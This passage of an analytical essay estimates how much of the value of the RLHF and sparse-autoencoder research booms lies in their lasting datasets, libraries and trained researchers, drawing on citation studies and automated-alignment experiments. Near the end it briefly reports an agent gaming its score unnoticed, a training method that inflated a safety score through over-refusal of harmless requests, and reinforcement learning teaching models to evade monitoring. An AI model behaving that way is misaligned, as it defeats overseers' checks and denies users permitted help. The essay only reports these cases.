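These careers show that RLHF researchers stayed in demand, but they are weak evidence of what the researchers learned from RLHF. Schulman had co-founded OpenAI, and Christiano had been writing about alignment before the team existed. Both would probably have had successful careers without RLHF. The InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al.) has 20 authors, and those whose later work is easy to find are mostly the best known.

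Christiano argues that building RLHF was valuable experience. Some alignment researchers dismissed more ambitious proposals as too complicated to work in practice, and he thinks they would have been less pessimistic if they had built something like RLHF. He also thinks people who have turned one idea into a working system will be better at doing so with the next, even if it is very different. The libraries are some evidence for this, since training on verifiable rewards turned out to require the same engineering as RLHF.

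The same experience also helps companies build more capable products, which some people in AI safety consider harmful. One commenter on Christiano's post compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities and attributed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that other changes mattered more and that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. He roughly guessed that the work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Whatever the size of the effect, not every job that an RLHF specialist gets should be counted as a benefit to alignment.

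### What employers look for

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Most interviewees worked on technical safety, and some on policy. The report summarises impressions and gives no counts, and MATS has an interest in what employers say about fellowships. It is still useful because employers' views don't depend on how alumni rate themselves.

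These organisations lacked senior researchers most of all. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so even organisations with money to hire were choosing people who needed little supervision. This helps to explain why so many of the 2024 fellows ended up working independently. Many people had learned to do research at the same time, and there weren't enough experienced researchers to supervise them all.

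Employers found research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and drop bad ones without constant guidance, the most valuable skill and the hardest to teach. They also wanted people who could navigate a large existing codebase and work on it with others. A fellow who spends three months training SAEs in a small project may develop research taste but gets little practice working on a large shared codebase. In the 2024 follow-up, most fellows who answered a survey about their plans worried about their technical readiness. Their concerns included job advertisements that asked for three to five years of engineering experience.

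Leading AI companies separate research jobs from jobs putting safety methods into products. They usually fill the product jobs with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. Conmy and Engels could work on Gemini's probes because they were inside Google, and an equally good probe researcher outside it would have had a much harder time doing so.

Employers relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong reference from someone they trusted, and gave little weight to general academic praise. Similarly, the study of doctoral admissions found that the disadvantage of changing discipline shrank by about three-quarters if one of an applicant's references came from someone who published in the new field, although the evidence is only suggestive. Contacts may therefore be the most useful thing an SAE researcher takes to a new subject, especially if a mentor such as Nanda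 has already moved there.

At the time of the interviews, most technical organisations still preferred what MATS calls iterators, who run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. Both booms trained plenty of them, because a popular method gives newcomers many experiments to try. But most of the organisations expected that within two years, as AI took over more of this work, they would place more value on people who could start new lines of research. They also reported that senior engineers got more out of AI tools than juniors, who tended to accept bad code without noticing.

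Some of the employers wanted fellowships to last longer, because three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Others wanted trials of about four weeks, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

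## What share of each boom's value these products hold

To compare the lasting products with the rest of what a boom leaves behind, let M be the value of the method in use, K the value of the knowledge of what works, and P the value of the lasting products, including trained people. The products' share is then

share = P / (M + K + P)

Each letter stands for counterfactual value, the difference something made compared with what would have happened without it. If a company trains an assistant with TRL, for example, the benefit of training on preferences counts toward M, and only the engineering time the library saved counts toward P. Nobody has measured M, K or P for either boom, but the split is still useful because some conclusions hold across a wide range of guesses for their values.

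### Estimating what one product is worth

Some users of a product would otherwise have rebuilt it, so it saves them the cost of doing that. Others would have gone without, and they gain whatever it adds to their work. Over the product's life,

net value = U × [ q × C + (1 − q) × v ] − cost of making it

where U is the number of uses, q is the chance that a user would have rebuilt the product, C is what rebuilding would have cost, and v is the average gain to a user who would have gone without.

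A product's total use, U, depends on how quickly the product loses value. If use falls by a fraction d each year, U is the first year's use divided by d. For example, if a product is used 30 times in its first year and its use halves each year, its total use is 60 (30 + 15 + 7.5 and so on).

Suppose a dictionary of model features costs 100 units to make, and 60 projects use it. If 20% of them (12 projects) would otherwise have trained their own, the dictionary saves 1,200 units, or 1,100 after subtracting its cost. If only 2% would have, it saves 120 units, or 20 after subtracting its cost. In that second case, if the other 98% would not otherwise have run, and each is worth 5 units more than what its researchers would have done instead, together they add about 294 units, which is nearly all of the dictionary's value.

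Sixty projects use the dictionary in both cases, so even a perfect count of users couldn't distinguish the two. The answer depends on what the users would have done without it, and hardly anyone asks them.

Groups also rarely need to rebuild everything. A group that needs one SAE at one layer saves only the work of training that SAE, not the several hundred others in the suite. If 20% of the 60 projects would have trained their own SAEs but needed only a tenth of the dictionary, the saving is again 120 units instead of 1,200.

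People who go without a product usually use something else, so v is the gain over the next best option. It can be zero or negative. For example, a company that wanted to detect harmful prompts, as in Google DeepMind's test, would have been better off with a linear probe than with Gemma Scope.

How much credit a product should get also depends on when someone else would have made something similar. If another laboratory would have released a similar dictionary a year later, the first dictionary should be credited only with the work it made possible in that year.

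### Why downloads, stars and citations don't measure value

Downloads, stars and citations are some evidence of how widely people know a product, but not of q, C or v. A library with a million downloads and an equally good free competitor may have less counterfactual value than one with 50 users who couldn't do their work without it.

Download and star counts are poor measures even of use. In Hugging Face's comparison of training libraries, two of the projects had no download figure, and Tinker had 363,300 downloads a month but only 3,000 stars. Tinker is a managed cloud service, so its package mostly gives users access to someone else's machines. Hugging Face also says that most uses of TRL are private and that outsiders largely can't see the projects built on it.

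Citation counts miss companies that use a dataset without publishing, and they include papers that mention it only as history. A paper that cites UltraFeedback to criticise its labels counts as much as one that trains on it.

### How the same value gets counted twice

Suppose a study worth 10 units uses circuit-tracer, TransformerLens and the Gemma Scope transcoders, and would not have happened if any one of them were missing. Each product then has a counterfactual value of 10 units, so adding them up gives 30 units, three times the study's value.

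When tools are substitutes, adding up their separate counterfactual values leads to the opposite mistake, an underestimate. Circuit-tracer can now use nnsight in place of TransformerLens, so losing either library alone would barely reduce the study's value. Their separate values add up to about zero, although losing both would reduce the study's value by 10.

The safest approach is to value the products together, by asking what the field would lose if all of them disappeared. How to divide that total among them is then a matter of convention.

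Software comparisons can also double-count users. Hugging Face's table omits Unsloth and Axolotl, which run on TRL, but includes LLaMA-Factory, which is listed there as using TRL for DPO and PPO. Adding LLaMA-Factory's users to TRL's therefore counts some people twice. Similarly, a researcher who learned from the TransformerLens tutorials, took ARENA's course and then joined MATS may be counted as a success in the results of all three.

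### Evidence from cell lines and mice

Economists have studied the value of shared research products in biology, where experiments often depend on a particular cell line or strain of mouse. In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2006) examined biological resource centres, which authenticate, preserve and distribute such materials. Papers whose materials are in these collections get more citations, but perhaps only because the collections attract materials from important papers. To test whether being in a collection itself raises citations, they looked at materials that entered one long after publication, often for reasons unrelated to the materials.

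*How research goes viral* (Dizikes, 2012) describes the published version of the study, which compared two similar groups of 108 articles. The first group's materials moved suddenly from less accessible collections to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest centre of its kind, while the second group's materials stayed as accessible as before. Citations to the first group rose by 57% to 135% after the move.

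This method is called difference in differences. If citations to the affected articles rise from 10 to 15 a year while citations to the comparison articles rise from 10 to 12, the method attributes only the difference between 12 and 15, a rise of 25%, to the move.

*A Penny for your Quotes?*, an earlier presentation by Furman and Stern (2007), suggests how misleading a simpler comparison would be. Articles whose materials ended up in the collection drew 108% more citations than the comparison articles regardless of the deposit, and the deposit raised their citations by a further 91%. Anyone who compared the two groups afterwards would see nearly four times as many citations (2.08 × 1.91) and might credit the collection with the whole difference. People could make the same mistake with popular AI datasets, since many come from famous laboratories whose work would have been cited anyway.

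Furman and Stern also compared the cost per citation of doing research and of depositing materials. University biology research in the 1980s cost at least $2,400 per citation. Depositing a material cost about $10,000 and brought between 8.1 and 36.8 extra citations over five years, or about $270 to $1,240 per citation. They concluded that deposits were 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as paying for another experiment, though dividing $2,400 by their costs per citation gives only about 2 to 9 times.

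Access to engineered mice provides a second test. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds, Cre-lox mice and Oncomice. Scientists who wanted to share them had to pay a fee, report to DuPont every year and give it rights over any commercial results. Agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999 removed most of these restrictions for academics. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) tracked citations to 2,223 articles that introduced new mice. The agreements affected about a tenth of them.

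Annual citations to the affected articles rose by 24% relative to the others. Citations by senior researchers who had never cited the article before rose by 28%, compared with 11% for those who had. The effect grew from 17% in the years up to 2003 to 34.5% in 2004–2006. The published version, *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), adds that openness did not reduce the creation of new mice, so sharing apparently didn't discourage the people who made them.

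Much of the gain, then, came from newcomers. They correspond to the projects in the invented example that would not otherwise have run. An estimate that counts only savings to people who would have rebuilt the product would miss them.

The size of these effects may not carry over to AI. Both studies measure benefit only by citations, and some of the increase may have come at the expense of other research, because a biologist who starts using a newly available mouse stops doing something else. Murray and colleagues argue that scientists changed what they worked on, not just what they cited, which makes it more likely that other research lost out.

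The gain from access also depends on what alternatives researchers have. Citations rose by 32% for the articles on Cre-lox mice, which had been hard to get, and by 21% for those on Oncomice, which were already available informally from a large non-profit laboratory. Murray and colleagues think the difference in prior availability explains part of this gap. Someone without Gemma Scope can often use a linear probe or train a small SAE, so the gain from access to it may be smaller still.

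Biological materials also keep their value longer than a dictionary for Gemma 2, which will be of little use to someone studying the models of 2040. Furman and Stern give the example of a bacterium that Thomas Brock found in the hot springs of Yellowstone in 1967. The preserved bacterium was still usable 16 years later, when one of its enzymes became essential to a standard method of copying DNA.

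The studies measure the value of sharing something that already exists. This fits HH-RLHF, which Anthropic had collected for its own models and could release for very little money. It fits Gemma Scope less well, because Google DeepMind used a great deal of computing to build it largely for other people.

No one seems to have done a comparable study of AI products. The release of Qwen-Scope in May 2026 might allow one. Researchers could compare how the number of interpretability papers on Qwen models changed after the release with the change for similar open models that got no such suite. They would have to account for companies making suites for models that are already popular.

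### RLHF: a small share of a large total

Most companies that train assistants use RLHF or a closely related method, so M is very large. Suppose M is 1,000 units, K is 100 and P is 50. The products then hold about 4% of the value. If M doubled, their share would fall to about 2%, but the datasets and libraries would be as useful as before, so a small share doesn't show that the products were a poor investment.

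Both M and P may be too high. If Christiano is right that someone would have developed RLHF eventually, M should count only the value of having it sooner. Cutting M to 100 for this reason would, by itself, raise the products' share to 20%. But someone would eventually have written a training library too, so P needs the same discount, and the share may end up close to where it started.

Software probably makes up most of P, because companies and universities now use it to train models on verifiable rewards. The datasets are easy to overvalue. A student who downloads HH-RLHF would never have spent $500,000 on labels, so multiplying its downloads by the price of a new labelling contract would greatly overstate its value.

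A recent experiment allows a rough comparison of data with knowledge. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. One was sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief. When the agents could use any training method, their best attempt closed 26.4% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

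When the agents could only fine-tune on public datasets, without changing the data or the training objective, they closed 6.0% of the gap. Letting them write and generate their own data didn't help, as they closed only 4.5%. The figure rose to 18.7% when they could also train the model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself. Steering that copy away from sycophancy before the model learned from it seems to account for most of the remaining gap.

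In this case, knowing how to train mattered far more than having the data. The result covers only one kind of behaviour, with one run for each set of restrictions, and Chen and colleagues did not check these runs on tests the agents hadn't been optimizing for. Still, it fits the view that K is worth more than the datasets, because the agents could find the better training methods in published papers.

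### SAEs: the share depends on the value of knowledge

The value of using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is disputed. Smith and colleagues suggested that the field had invested too much in them, but still wanted cheaper ways to train them. The value of using SAEs is therefore probably above zero, but much smaller than people hoped in 2024.

If M is small, the products' share depends mostly on K, as these invented figures show:

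| Boom and assumption | M | K | P | Products' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, with full credit for the method | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 4% |
| RLHF, with credit only for having it sooner | 100 | 100 | 50 | 20% |
| SAEs, if the knowledge is worth little | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| SAEs, if the knowledge is worth a lot | 10 | 170 | 20 | 10% |

Negative results make K hard to value. Learning that linear probes often do better than SAEs keeps a company from building the wrong monitor and researchers from spending more years on the same idea. But some of this knowledge was needed only because people put so much effort into SAEs during the boom.

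On the other hand, the idea was promising enough that somebody would have tried it, and testing it properly in two or three years may have been better than leaving it untested for ten. Researchers also learned things from the boom that don't depend on SAEs. For example, Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well simple probes work on a task as complicated as detecting harmful intent.

The products contributed to this knowledge. Smith and colleagues ran their test on Gemma Scope, and Wu and colleagues used it for AxBench. If every group had needed to train its own SAEs first, the disappointing results would have taken longer and might have been easier to blame on poor training. Part of K therefore depends on P, and nobody can divide the credit between them exactly.

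SAE products could hold a high share of the boom's value even if the boom was not a success. If a boom left one slightly useful library and no useful method or knowledge, the library would hold 100% of the value. It makes more sense for a funder to compare the products' value with their cost than with the value of everything else the boom produced.

### Products that few people outside the method need

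Many users of SAE products are studying SAEs, so counting every paper as a benefit assumes that SAE research is valuable, which is in dispute. This is a good objection to most estimates of the dictionaries' value, but it applies less to TransformerLens and Neuronpedia, and hardly at all to the training libraries.

Public products may also not matter to the companies that build the most capable models, which have their own data and software. If the most important alignment work happens inside those companies, public tools may mainly serve people whose work has less effect.

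But public products do reach the companies in some ways. Chen and colleagues, working at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, used public datasets and open models. They also had a Claude Sonnet 5 agent create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best data, about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

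This experiment covered only the ten behaviours, so it doesn't show how Anthropic trains the models it sells. But a company with plenty of private data still found a use for public data. The result also counts against very large datasets, such as the roughly 300,000 preference pairs Ai2 used for Tulu 3.

### Software that also makes models more capable

A more serious problem is that people also use the training libraries to make models more capable. Some people in AI safety think faster progress in capabilities is dangerous because it leaves less time to learn how to control the models, so they might count part of P as negative.

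Suppose a library saves safety researchers 100 units of work but also speeds up AI progress, which sets safety back by 150. Its net value for safety is −50. If M and K together are worth 70, the total is 20 and the products' share is −50 / 20, or −250%, which is meaningless. When a part can be negative, giving M, K and P separately is better than calculating a share.

The harm these products do should be judged by the same counterfactual test as their benefit. If the leading companies rely on internal software, public libraries do little to speed them up, so people who dismiss the libraries as irrelevant to those companies can't also blame them for much of the companies' progress. The libraries probably speed up smaller developers more, because those developers would have found it harder to write their own software. But since several competing libraries exist, removing any one of them would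 slow these developers only slightly.

Without the libraries, safety researchers would also find it harder to study reinforcement learning, including how it can teach models to evade monitoring. Whether the libraries do more good than harm depends mainly on how harmful one thinks a small acceleration is, and counting users can't settle that. This objection applies less to interpretability software, but it still applies, since Alibaba's Qwen team has used SAEs to improve its models' training.

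### How AI agents change the value of the products

AI agents are making software easier to replace. For example, Lin recently built Neuronpedia's interp-engine from scratch with AI assistance, directing and checking the work. Lin expects many researchers to use it through their own agents.

In the invented example, suppose the cost of rebuilding the dictionary falls from 100 units to 10. The 12 projects that would have trained their own now save 120 units in total instead of 1,200. More projects would be willing to train their own at the lower cost, but even if half of all the projects (30) were, the total saving would be only 300 units.

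Replacement costs won't fall equally for every product. An agent can write the code to train a dictionary suite, but someone still has to pay for the computing and for storing petabytes of activations. An agent can only guess at what people prefer, so it can't replace a record of their preferences. The cost of replacing software is therefore likely to fall fastest, although a library that thousands of people have tested is still worth more than an untested copy.

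Agents also use public products heavily. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 training methods, and 88% of them, more than 1,400, used an existing public dataset such as BeaverTails, a 2023 collection of human preferences. A single project can add this many uses, so counts of use will mean even less as agents do more of the research. Human researchers in the study also reused old data. One proposed keeping OpenAssistant's prompts but replacing its human-written answers with new ones written by the model.

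The effect of agents on the value of trained researchers is harder to judge. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising directions than researchers to work on them. If so, trained researchers have been valuable partly because they are scarce, and agents could ease the shortage.

Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea, which Chen and colleagues then tested. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and on all seven a team of five agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

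Agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, excluding their GPUs, while one human idea could cost $1,200. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which describes an earlier experiment, reports a cost of $22 an hour, including model training. At that rate, the agents' work would cost about $700.

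Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. But giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their scores. This suggests that one more idea from an experienced person adds little when success is easy to measure. It doesn't mean that human ideas are useless, because the agents with and without a starting idea had all read the same literature, much of it by earlier human researchers.

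People still had to decide what to measure. When agents trained a model to resist malicious instructions using a single test, they closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. The model improved by only 2.0% on a second test of the same behaviour and got worse on a third. In a longer run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the method with the best safety score achieved it by making the model refuse more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this, and a check they set up in advance rejected the method. Researchers could have learned to expect such problems from either boom.

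*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested another kind of judgment, choosing between research proposals. Safety researchers scored proposals that Claude had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong views. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

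The gap is uncertain, because each model's score could be off by about 10 points. The human figure is also flattering, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, so it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. Baig and colleagues think later models could close the gap.

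These results suggest that, for now, researchers who can choose a good question and notice a misleading answer have an advantage over those who mainly run experiments quickly. It is less certain how much protection that judgment offers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment work is hard to check, and that agents may produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. In a small example from Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a researcher who knew the task well missed that an agent had spent part of a run gaming its score, and the team found out only by analysing the logs afterwards.
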